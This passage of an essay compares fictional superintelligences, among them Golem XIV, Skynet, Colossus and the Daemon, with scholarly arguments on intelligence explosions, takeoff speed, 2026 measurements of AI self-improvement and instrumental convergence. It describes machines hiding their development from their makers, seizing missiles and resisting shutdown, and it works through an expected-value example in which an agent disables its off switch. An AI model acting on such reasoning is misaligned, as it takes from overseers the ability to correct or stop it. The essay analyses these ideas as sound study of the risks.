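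In the *Lightspeed* interview, Vinge says he designed the galaxy of *A Fire Upon the Deep* to try to get around the limits that the singularity places on science-fiction writers. He assumed that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy, which he calls a "magical" assumption. Near the galactic core lie the Unthinking Depths, where even human-level intelligence cannot exist. Next comes a zone where people can think but cannot travel faster than light. Further out is the Beyond, which allows faster-than-light ships but no superhuman minds, and outside that is the Transcend, where the Powers live. Vinge points out that without this assumption, he could have included all these settings only by spreading the story over a long period as technology improved.

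The characters spend most of the book in the zones where Vinge can describe what they think. The Powers appear through their effects or their agents. One Power, Old One, assembles a man named Pham Nuwen from frozen remains and speaks through him. After a hostile Power called the Blight kills Old One, Pham is left with fragments of a plan that he can carry out but, like the losing player in Yudkowsky's chess game, cannot fully understand.

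In this galaxy, the better minds are always in zones further out, which again suggests that intelligence comes in a single order from low to high. The Tines, in the same novel, are a counterexample. They are packs of doglike animals in which no single animal is intelligent but a group of about four to six forms a person. Vinge says he had noticed that group minds in fiction usually had huge numbers of members and rarely a handful. He also says that making the animals doglike spared him a lot of explanation, since readers already know how dogs behave alone and in packs. A Tine's mind is very strange but not superior to a human one, and Vinge could write from its point of view.

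Vinge names Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) as the best treatment of the singularity itself and calls it probably the most courageous attempt. The book follows events from roughly the 2010s to the 2070s, and Vinge adds that even Stross did not seriously claim that its last decade would resemble his description.

### The machine that lectures

Lem let his machine talk at length, a risk the others avoided. *Golem XIV* is written as a scholarly volume from 2047. It opens with a foreword by a scientist, Irving T. Creve, and a hostile introduction by a retired general. The rest consists of instructions for visitors, two long lectures by the computer, and an afterword. Lem published the first lecture in 1973 and the complete book in 1981.

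Creve tells how the Pentagon spent decades building computers to replace its strategists. "Golem" stands for "General Operator, Long-range, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodeling". The designers give the machines something like an instinct to obey the President, because a machine might argue its way out of an ethical code. When a professor warns that a sufficiently advanced computer could question even that instinct, officials mock him. In the war games of 2020, Golem VI defeats a staff of the best West Point graduates. Three years later, Golem XII refuses to work with a general after a routine assessment of his IQ. It also insults three members of a Senate commission, and the authorities dismantle it.

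Its replacement, Golem XIV, attends a meeting about the annual plans for nuclear attack. It says it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it doesn't change its mind when its owners threaten to dismantle it too. In the second lecture it explains that it refused because the strategy was futile, not because it hated evil. The project's last hope is an even more powerful computer called Honest Annie ("Annie" is short for "annihilator"). After nine months of education, Annie stops answering anyone. Creve puts the total cost at $276 billion, for which the United States got "a set of luminal philosophers", computers that think with light. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology takes the two remaining computers on permanent loan.

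Before Golem speaks, Lem has people describe meeting it. Lights in the conference room show how much of the machine is engaged, usually between a hundredth and a tenth. In its early days at MIT, it lost its listeners daily by suddenly becoming too difficult to follow. It can model a visitor's mind well enough to predict what the person will say much later. Creve and his colleague Richard Popp disagree about whether it has any interest in people. Nobody at MIT knows what Golem wants or what would count as winning for it. The book still attracts readers curious about AI. Marginal Revolution's *How did Stanislaw Lem imagine advanced computer intelligence?* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Creve calls Golem's behaviour unpredictable, since it may be courteous on one occasion and unreachable on another.

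Lem also explains why people cannot follow Golem. Elsewhere in the same collection, an advertisement for an encyclopedia of the future describes "metalangs", languages in which one word stands for a whole network of human concepts. Golem has found eighteen levels of these languages within its reach and calculated that five more exist beyond it, but it mostly uses the third. Lem prints one third-level sentence, which looks like nonsense, and explains that it would take about 135 years to say in a human language. A translation exists in principle, but nobody would live long enough to hear all of it. This is more careful than Adams's 42 or Jonze's "post-verbal" conversation, because the obstacle is the length of a human life rather than anything mysterious about the thought itself.

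In the second lecture, Golem says that minds do not rise smoothly. It asks its audience to imagine inflating a human brain like a balloon, so that its IQ climbs to 200, 300 and 400. At certain heights the brain enters a "zone of silence", where its old functions fail before new ones can replace them. Natural selection cannot get a species across this zone, because the individuals in between would die. Golem crossed by dividing itself into two parts, one of which rebuilt the other, with an emergency routine to revive it if the attempt failed. It later learned that the routine could not have worked, and it admits that it had "more luck than sense". Golem XIII, which the engineers scrapped for a "schizophrenic defect", had taken a different route, climbed higher and got stuck.

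In *Golem XIV*, Lem omits or contradicts most of the beliefs that the other devices encourage. IQ stops being useful at the first barrier between levels of intelligence. Each barrier has several ways through, and a mind cannot tell beforehand which lead further, so the growth of intelligence resembles the branching tree of evolution more than a ladder. A superior mind can fail by chance, as one does in the book. Trial and error remains necessary, because a mind would need the abilities of the next level to calculate a safe way up to it. Lem is less cautious about ordinary science. Golem claims that it and Annie carry out their research "within ourselves", in something between thinking and creating, and neither seems to need a laboratory.

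Annie never speaks in the book, so she can be as great as Golem says she is. According to Golem, she needs no electricity because she releases nuclear energy by thinking. It says she could also do this at a great distance, but takes no interest in human affairs. Golem compares itself to Gulliver, a giant among the Lilliputians who would be tiny in Brobdingnag. Lem makes Golem more believable by placing a silent machine above it, because Golem too then has something it cannot understand.

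The lectures still reflect the views and knowledge of their human author. Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*, a page on the writer's official website, quotes Lem as saying that many of Golem's views on humanity's accidental origin are his own, expressed with "more emphasis and pathos". Golem's physics is also that of Lem's lifetime, and it includes an error that a superintelligence would presumably have avoided. Golem says that Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking found the limits of Einstein's physics a quarter of a century after Einstein died, which would be 1980, but they published their joint theorem in 1970.

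Eventually Golem falls silent as well. Cannonball Read's *Golem XIV* (2021), a reader's review, summarizes the afterword, in which the two machines have somehow escaped their physical existence and Popp speculates about where they went. Samantha leaves in much the same way. Withdrawal spares the writer from inventing what the machine does next or explaining why it hasn't already solved everyone's problems. It also leaves the impression that a superior mind would naturally lose interest in people. Creve goes further and argues that Golem is no danger to humanity because it doesn't care about power. The general replies that Golem hid its transformation from its makers until they could no longer control it, and Lem doesn't settle the argument.

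### Gods, satire and metaphor

A common defence of all these machines is that they were never meant as predictions. On this view, science fiction tells dramas to a human audience, and its computers stand for gods, governments or difficult lovers. Hermann (2020), in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, reads *Ex Machina* as a film about suppression and deception among people. TU Wien's *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* makes the same argument about a film in which a man overcomes his prejudice against robot servants. It argues that such a film is about how people treat underprivileged people and does not make anyone think about robots at all.

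The defence that these stories are metaphors is partly a claim about how people should read them and partly a claim about how they do. Hermann's title is a warning, which would be unnecessary if everyone already read the stories that way. Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, describes how archetypes from popular culture shape the general perception of AI. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that literal readings do real damage, and suggests that Kubrick was himself misled by a story AI scientists had told when he made *2001*. Goode notes that people often read robot rebellions as parables, but that journalists also use Skynet as shorthand for the dangers of actual systems. Measuring how much such stories change people's beliefs requires surveys and experiments.

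*Her* fits the defence well. Almost everything Samantha does has a human equivalent. She is a partner who grows faster than Theodore, makes friends he can't talk to and leaves him. The figure of 8,316 is there to hurt him, and 640 or 10,000 would hurt him as much. A viewer who ignored the technology would miss little of the story. But the film depends on the assumption that a machine with enough speed and company would outgrow people within months, and a viewer can absorb that assumption while thinking mainly about the romance.

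The defence works less well for *Golem XIV*. The foreword is plainly satire on the arms race, so the price it gives for a luminal philosopher doesn't need to be realistic. But Lem agreed with much of what Golem says about evolution in the lectures. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* treats him as a forecaster, mainly because of his non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae* (1964), and lists *Golem XIV* among the stories in which he explored the same themes. A reader could therefore reasonably take the zones of silence as a serious proposal about minds. The proposal is interesting, but Lem supports it only with the statements of a fictional computer.

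## The intelligence explosion as a plot and as an argument

Lem's Golem needs luck to climb from one level of intelligence to the next, and its sister machine gets stuck on the way. Good expected the climb to be nearly automatic. He presented the idea in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft of the paper that April and amended it in May 1964, according to his note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good favored building such machines. The paper's first sentence, which heads organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

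### Good's argument

The argument is three sentences long. An ultraintelligent machine is defined as one that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

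Much of machine design is intellectual work, but it also requires manufacturing and experiments. A factory has to make the chip that a designer plans, and AI researchers usually learn whether a training method works by trying it on thousands of processors. A machine that outperforms every individual engineer, as Good's definition requires, might still be worse at designing machines than a company of several thousand engineers with their own laboratories, though people could run thousands of copies of the machine if they had enough computers.

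The next step in the argument is from "better than us at design" to "able to design something better than itself". If human engineers spend 20 years on the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer could have produced the same machine sooner. This does not strictly imply that the better designer could produce a superior machine, since the next improvement may be much harder to find. In practice it probably could make some improvement, because it would be a strange coincidence if the first design that worked were also the best one possible.

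The weakest step in the argument is Good's unstated assumption that the process repeats without soon running out of gains. If the first new generation is 10% better than its designer, the next 5% better, the next 2.5% and so on, every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the original. The time each generation takes matters as much as the size of its improvement. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of generations fits into two years. But if each takes twice as long as the one before, the tenth alone takes 512 years.

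### How stories compress it

Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a *takeoff* and describe it by how long it takes. The best-known takeoff in film is probably the one in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), which takes up less than a minute of dialogue. A reprogrammed Terminator explains that Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Terminator Wiki gives the same dates, which are 25 days apart. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet fires missiles at Russia to provoke a counterattack. The screenplay's opening narration, which Rhizome quotes, puts the deaths of three billion people on 29 August.

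A quantity that grows at a geometric rate multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If Skynet became a million times more capable in those 25 days, it doubled about every 30 hours, but nobody in the film gives a figure or explains what was growing. The film also doesn't show Skynet designing a better machine before the war. Skynet learns and then becomes self-aware, which is different from becoming superintelligent.

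The closest thing to Good's loop in the film depends on time travel. Miles Dyson, a Cyberdyne engineer, bases his revolutionary processor on the broken chip of an earlier Terminator, which Skynet had sent back from the future. "It didn't work, but it gave us ideas", he says in a line quoted in Filmsite's *Terminator 2*. Skynet thus helps cause its own invention, and nobody in the story has to make the breakthrough from scratch.

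Roger Williams's novel about a benevolent machine, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (written in 1994 and 1995, published in 2002), does show some of the earlier work. The second chapter begins with a demonstration in which the programmer, Lawrence, watches Intellect 39 argue with people who doubt that computers can think. Intellect 39 has a low-resolution camera for an eye and imitates facial expressions with the camera's focus mechanism and a red status light. The Intellects have limited memory and respond slowly, and the number 39 suggests a long line of predecessors.

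The pace changes with Lawrence's next machine, Prime Intellect, which runs on processors that exploit a fictional physical effect. It works out that the effect reaches much further than the engineers knew. It "suddenly gained the power to manipulate matter and energy at will", according to TV Tropes' *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, and shortly afterwards it moves humanity into a simulated world where nobody can come to harm. Prime Intellect can rearrange matter by thinking, so it needs no factories or suppliers and never faces the delays that would hold up a very fast thinker in reality.

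In a later note, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams says that this event effectively happens in 1988. He also recalls that people began to plan for such a transition after he wrote the book, and credits them with coining the word "Singularity", but Vinge had been using the word in print since 1983.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the 1970 film of Jones's novel, the takeoff involves two machines. The American defence computer opens a line to its Soviet counterpart and begins with simple multiplication. Within hours, the two are exchanging mathematics that their makers cannot follow.

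Stross's *Accelerando* tells nine linked stories about three generations of one family, during an intelligence explosion that lasts for decades. Uploaded lobsters, self-running companies and copies of human minds all take part in it, with no single machine at the centre. Between scenes, Stross reports how much computing power the solar system now contains. Machines eventually dismantle the inner planets to build more computers, and their descendants run an economy in which ordinary people can no longer compete. Because the change is slow, the characters have time to file lawsuits, marry, lose their money and move further from the Sun.

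A ten-year takeoff is too slow for most storytellers. A film lasts about two hours and works best if the same few people are present throughout. Over ten years, those people would change jobs, parliaments would hold inquiries, and several competitors would build machines about as good as the first. One machine is easier to portray and to hate than several, and a takeoff that happens in a single night creates a deadline and leaves no time to call in the army. Failed experiments are the hardest part to include because they don't advance the plot, even though they take up most of the time in research.

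Scholarly accounts vary far more than the films do. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found accounts in which the takeoff lasts anywhere from a few hours to several decades. He also found that critics often attack film plots believing they are attacking the scholarly hypotheses. Showing that Skynet is absurd does not refute Good's argument, and a convincing film would not have proved it.

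### The arithmetic of a takeoff

A simple equation shows how much depends on the assumption that gains keep coming. Let *I* stand for how good an AI system is at improving AI. It starts at 1 and grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*p*

The constant *c* sets the initial speed, here 1 per year. The exponent *p* determines how much a better system speeds up progress. If *p* is 0.5, a system four times as good makes progress only twice as fast. If *p* is 1, it makes progress four times as fast, and if *p* is 2, sixteen times as fast. The time in years needed to reach a level *I* is the natural logarithm of *I* when *p* is 1, and (*I*^(1−*p*) − 1) / (1 − *p*) otherwise.

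| *p* | Time to double | Time to rise a thousandfold | Time to rise a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 61 years | 1,998 years |
| 0.9 | 8.6 months | 10 years | 30 years |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 1.1 | 8.0 months | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 2 | 6.0 months | just under 1 year | just under 1 year |

With *p* at 2, the system takes six months to double and almost the whole year to become a thousand times better. It then goes from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement in about eight hours and 45 minutes. So the film-maker's single night is mathematically possible, but only after a year in which people could have noticed something. The formula gives an infinite *I* at exactly one year, but it stops describing anything real before then, because energy, materials or the speed of light would have limited the growth.

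The time to the first doubling differs by less than two months between *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 1.1, but the millionfold rise takes 1,998 years at *p* = 0.5 and seven and a half years at *p* = 1.1. A forecaster who had watched only the beginning, with imprecise instruments, could hardly tell which of the two was under way.

The choice of scale can mislead them too. Steady exponential growth looks like a straight line on Epoch AI's capability index, so a straight line can represent very rapid change. A bend in the line may partly reflect how the designers built the scale.

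Writers choose the value of *p* by deciding what happens next. "A geometric rate" is *p* = 1 with an enormous *c*. Prime Intellect's sudden omnipotence is more like *p* = 2, and Lem's zones of silence are levels at which growth stops until a mind finds a way across. Readers can't tell from the stories alone which of these choices is more realistic.

### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that the argument should focus on a single mind. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always specialized for an environment and cannot rise far beyond what that environment supports. He held that most human problem-solving ability lies in language, books and tools rather than in individual brains. Many people with exceptional IQs never solve an exceptional problem. He added that science already improves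 itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, yet it seems to advance at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

Yudkowsky answered in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that brains matter a great deal even when the environment is the same. A chimpanzee raised in a human home is surrounded by language and books but does not learn to read. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, yet humans have designed spacecraft with them. The history of science provides little evidence about the value of better brains, because scientists have always had the same kind of brain.

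Both men may be partly right, since a brain and its surroundings can each limit what the other makes possible. Chollet's case is weakest for knowledge that people have already written down, because a machine can learn from a whole library of text. It is stronger in fields such as medicine, where a machine has to wait for the results of experiments.

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), an essay for *The New Yorker*, the fiction writer Ted Chiang objected to the idea that a mind can make itself smarter. His best example is the compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a processor. A good compiler can translate its own source code, and the new copy runs faster. But when the new copy compiles the same code, it produces the same program again, so the improvement ends after one round. Further gains require someone to think of a better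 method of compiling. Chiang's example of something that does improve itself is human civilization, in which many people build on one another's work.

The compiler example shows that a program able to work on itself need not keep getting better. It is less persuasive against Good's argument, because his machine is by definition good at thinking of new methods, and because he imagined a succession of machines rather than one that modifies itself. Chiang used the plot himself in "Understand" (1991), in which an experimental hormone treatment gives a brain-damaged man superhuman intelligence and he goes on to redesign his own mind.

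The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines could improve machines, but doubts that the gains would last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. Processor chips are the standard example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points out that performance often rises far more slowly than the resources put into it, as in computer chess, and that one slow stage can hold back the whole process, however fast the others become.

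Bostrom expects the difficulty to change differently. In *Superintelligence*, he expresses the speed of improvement as the effort and skill applied to the work ("optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). Once the machine does most of the work itself, its optimization power grows along with its intelligence. The speed of improvement is then proportional to intelligence raised to the power *p*, where *p* is 1 if recalcitrance stays constant, 0.5 if it doubles whenever intelligence quadruples, and 2 if it halves whenever intelligence doubles. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low for a machine near the human level, for instance because better algorithms could make sudden use of existing hardware and text. Such gains can be large, but a machine can gain from reading the existing text only once.

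In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looked for evidence in evolution. He noted that the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over a few million years, apparently without each increase requiring stronger selection than the last, and that the results became more impressive. This is decent evidence that better brains bring large returns in ability. It is much weaker evidence about *p*, because the ancestors did not design their children's brains, and greater intelligence did little to speed up the evolution that produced it.

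Thorstad's examples have a similar weakness. People did the research that improved chips, and better chips did not create more researchers. If AI systems do the research, progress adds researchers as well as making the remaining problems harder. Diminishing returns then slow the loop but do not necessarily stop it, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

### Measurements from 2026

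Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues attempted that measurement in September 2026 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They quote Good's "unquestionably" and show how his prediction can fail. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2, this efficiency has improved about 700-fold in seven years.

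Better algorithms can affect later research in two ways. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which then helps with the search. Economists express such effects as elasticities, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The exponent *p* in the equation above is also an elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues add the two effects and find the same dividing line at 1. If the sum is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and computers. At exactly 1 progress is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates by itself. If harder problems left the direct effect at 0.6, for example, help from AI would have to contribute more than 0.4 to bring the sum above 1.

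They combine several rough estimates to work out when AI progress would sustain its own acceleration. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort has produced about the same percentage increase in efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From these figures they calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

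The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had found no clear speedup from AI on engineering work. Anthropic staff more recently reported a fourfold speedup. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very unlikely to be accurate, but even if it is, the gain amounts to 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback loops appear to be strengthening but are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

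The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from an estimate for the first stage of training only. The same paper's estimate for the whole process is tenfold a year, which lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9%. But the 15% could just as easily be too low. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, without speeding up progress, the threshold rises to about 31%.

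Self-reported speedups add to the uncertainty. Taken literally, the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees reported to METR would satisfy the 15% condition if their model scored no more than about 17 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a programmer who works 12 times as fast does not make the whole company's research 12 times as fast, because much of the budget goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experimental runs rather than the final training of its products.

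Anthropic's own figures show the same gap between AI's share of the work and the speed of the result. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models. In a system card, a safety document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that same month. These findings are consistent, because if 26% of a project took no time and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast.

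Other evidence suggests a stronger loop. Anthropic has compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In late September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on where this might lead. It includes tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (Exame, September 2026). These extrapolations assume that the trend holds, and even if AI did automate the research, the gains could then grow or shrink.

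An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and expect AI to help much more with some parts of its own development than with others. If two necessary stages of training cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by nearly half and then stays there until someone improves the other stage. Some components also have a natural limit. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that share. Computing power may also run short, and local opposition may block new data centres. At least 20 American data-centre projects collapsed because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

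Skynet becomes a strategist, an engineer and a general at once, whereas a real acceleration might stay narrow. In software, games and much of mathematics, attempts can be checked quickly and definitively, so AI could race ahead there while improving only slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. They add that the acceleration could spread if a narrow system, while optimizing only for a benchmark score, came across a way of learning from very few examples. Other kinds of work might then improve quickly as well.

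## Whether great capability brings goals or power

An acceleration in AI research would make machines more capable. In films, it usually also gives them a will and an army, with the explanation that the machine "became self-aware". In the Terminator's account, Skynet gets its power before it wakes, when Congress votes to fund it and the armed forces take people out of decisions about strategic defence. Its capability comes from weeks of learning. The account includes no reason why Skynet wants to survive once it wakes at 2:14 a.m.

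Skynet would be just as dangerous to the people in the film if it were not conscious. It could start a war without any inner experience, provided it controlled the missiles and chose its actions so as to avoid a shutdown. Without the missiles, it could not start one even if it had feelings. To avoid a shutdown, it would have to take into account that its operators can switch it off, but a chess program takes threats to its king into account without feeling anything.

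Agency also comes in degrees. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) ranks programs by the complexity of their goals. Conventional software is at the bottom because it "just runs". Programs that optimize a number show basic goal-seeking. People and hypothetical machines of human-level generality are at the top, and they can adopt new goals as means to old ones and hide their goals. In the film, Skynet goes from near the bottom of this scale to the top in an instant.

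### Deep Thought, Colossus and the Daemon

Deep Thought, the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, is immensely capable but has almost no agency. It waits for a question, works on it and reports the answer. It has no plans for what people should do with that answer, which is 42, and it influences the galaxy only through the people who consult it.

That influence can still be large, since Deep Thought's makers build its successor, the Earth, on its advice. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* makes a similar argument in general terms. If someone asks a purely advisory AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself. It may be better at the job than anything else its owner has, so the best plan is likely to include letting it act. Deep Thought recommends a different machine, but in both cases an adviser with no ambitions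 can change the world a great deal if its clients keep agreeing to its plans.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government gives the computer its power. It seals Colossus inside a mountain with its own power supply, so that no enemy can interfere with it, and gives it control of the nuclear missiles before it has done anything. When the government cuts its link to the Soviet computer, Colossus fires a missile. Its intelligence helps it keep control, for instance by detecting that technicians are secretly disarming its warheads. But governments obey it because of the missiles, and without them it could only analyze information and communicate.

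The Soviet doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) sets off its buried bombs automatically if anyone attacks, and nobody can disarm it. It has no mind, yet it threatens the world as effectively as Colossus does. In both stories, a government makes the mistake of building a weapon it cannot stop.

In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), a simple program has very wide reach. Matthew Sobol, a dying computer game designer, leaves behind software that watches news sites for his obituary. When it appears, the program kills two programmers who worked on it, recruits followers through online games, and pays or threatens people into doing what it needs. The program understands very little. It is, in effect, a very long list of instructions of the form "if this happens, do that". It reacts to headlines it can recognize, and on the telephone it asks for simple answers it can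 process.

The Daemon has agency, since it pursues goals for months without human control, but its plans depend on Sobol's understanding, and human recruits do most of the physical work. Suarez makes this convincing by having Sobol anticipate almost everything. A real list of instructions would soon meet events its author had not foreseen. Suarez avoids this problem as Asimov did with the Machines, by knowing how the story ends. The novel is more realistic about access, since even a limited program can do a great deal with money, passwords and people who obey it.

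Literature had stupid but powerful machines long before computers. *Artificial Stupidity* (Falk, 2020) discusses Talus, the iron man in Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene* (1590–96), who serves Artegall, the knight of justice. Talus thrashes lawbreakers with a flail and applies the same rule in every case. He is completely obedient, but Artegall has to stop him from wiping out the inhabitants of an island. Artegall grows lazy, sends Talus to do the work he finds distasteful himself, and finally lets him loose across the whole realm without supervision. Falk worries that machines like this escape control without rebelling, because the people in charge stop paying attention.

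### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he defines intelligence as the ability to "deploy novel means to attain a goal". The goal comes from somewhere else, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that people have both the ability to reason and an urge to dominate rivals and collect resources because natural selection, which is a competition, produced both, but engineers don't need to add that urge when they build a reasoning machine.

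Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case that year in *Scientific American*. They argued that a drive to dominate comes from an animal's evolutionary history and that intelligence alone does not produce it. Lem had imagined something similar in Golem XIV, which refuses to serve the Pentagon but does not want to rule it either.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also rejects the takeover stories, but for nearly the opposite reason. She disputes Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals are "orthogonal", meaning that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips and which uses up the Earth's resources to do it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell answers that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a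 "pure rationality" that exists apart from emotions and cultural biases. Human intelligence seems to be one system in which desires, a sense of self and common sense all depend on each other. On this view, a machine intelligent enough to turn the planet into paperclips would also understand that this was absurd. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarizes a workshop talk in which she calls it a fallacy to describe intelligence "purely", without the limitations, strategies and goals of a particular kind of agent.

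Pinker's and Mitchell's arguments conflict, so although either could reassure a reader, it is hard to be reassured by both. Pinker, like Bostrom, separates goals from intelligence. If Pinker is right, a very intelligent machine will have whatever goals its makers give it, including bad ones. Mitchell argues that desires and selfhood come with high intelligence. If so, a superintelligence would probably want things for itself, perhaps including its own continued existence.

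Pinker answers the worry about bad goals by arguing that the ability to balance conflicting aims is part of intelligence, so a machine clever enough to rewire human brains would not misread a simple instruction. This is a good answer to stories in which the machine misunderstands, but a weaker one to the worry that a machine might understand people perfectly and still do something else, as a confidence trickster does.

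Mitchell also warns everyone in this debate, including those who agree with her, about "wishful mnemonics." The phrase comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who label part of a program GOAL or UNDERSTAND and then believe the label. Her modern example is Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who said that the goal of the Go program AlphaGo was to beat the best human players. She says AlphaGo's designers know that it has no goals in the human sense, but the public may not. One way to avoid the problem is to describe what a system does when someone obstructs it. A chess program will find another route to checkmate if its opponent blocks the first, but it will do nothing to stop someone from unplugging the computer.

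Whether AI counts as an agent depends partly on the definition of agency. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) requires an agent to have forethought, intention and the ability to monitor and reflect on itself. She argues that machines lack these abilities, so AI is a tool and people should keep it one. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses a much broader definition, under which a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state and adapts. He describes AI as "agency without intelligence" and says its achievement is to have separated successful action from the need to be intelligent.

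Floridi adds that machines often succeed because people have rebuilt the world around them. A dishwasher can clean plates without copying how a person washes them because engineers designed a box in which a simple machine can do the job, and people load it. Marked warehouse floors help robots in the same way, and websites that programs can read help software agents. This explains the Daemon better than any theory of its mind could, since Sobol's program can act widely only because so much of modern life already runs through computers. Margaryan and Floridi disagree more about the word "agent" than about the machines, and neither definition is enough to predict what a given system will do if it runs unattended for a week with access to a bank account.

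The engineer K. Eric Drexler questions whether a superintelligence has to be a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a large and growing set of AI services that each do a limited job, such as designing chips, writing software, translating, running simulations or checking results. Together they could do any task people can do. They could also develop new services, so much of Good's loop could run without any machine that has long-term plans of its own. People would decide which services to build and what to use them for.

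Drexler argues that agency is a design choice, so whether AI systems are agents depends on what people want to buy. He does not say that agents are impossible or safe. A forum post, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

### Useful goals and paying customers

The main reply to Pinker and LeCun is that a machine could have reason to seek power without any urge to dominate. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a chess-playing robot that plans its actions in the real world to win as many games as possible. It would resist being switched off, because a robot that is off wins no games, and it would have reason to acquire more computers and money. Stuart Russell makes the point about being switched off more briefly, saying that a robot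 cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Bostrom used the name *instrumental convergence* for the general claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more capable and obtaining resources.

Suppose a machine's objective gives it 1 point for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. The machine always finishes unless its operators switch it off first, which has a probability of 10%. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it can disable the switch, with a 2% risk of ruining the task, its expected score for doing so is 0.98. A machine that picks the option with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though it feels no fear and has no interest in power.

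The result depends on several assumptions, and changing any one of them can reverse it. If the objective gives the same full point for stopping on request, leaving the switch alone is worth 1 point and disabling it is worth only 0.98. If the machine models only a chessboard, it cannot consider the switch. Instrumental convergence is therefore a claim about agents that plan ahead and know something about their own situation, not about all clever systems.

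LeCun argued with Russell about this online in 2019 and said that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. His reply is weaker for modern AI systems, because designers mostly don't write their objectives as formulas. They train a system on huge numbers of examples and scores, and they cannot easily tell what it has learned to pursue.

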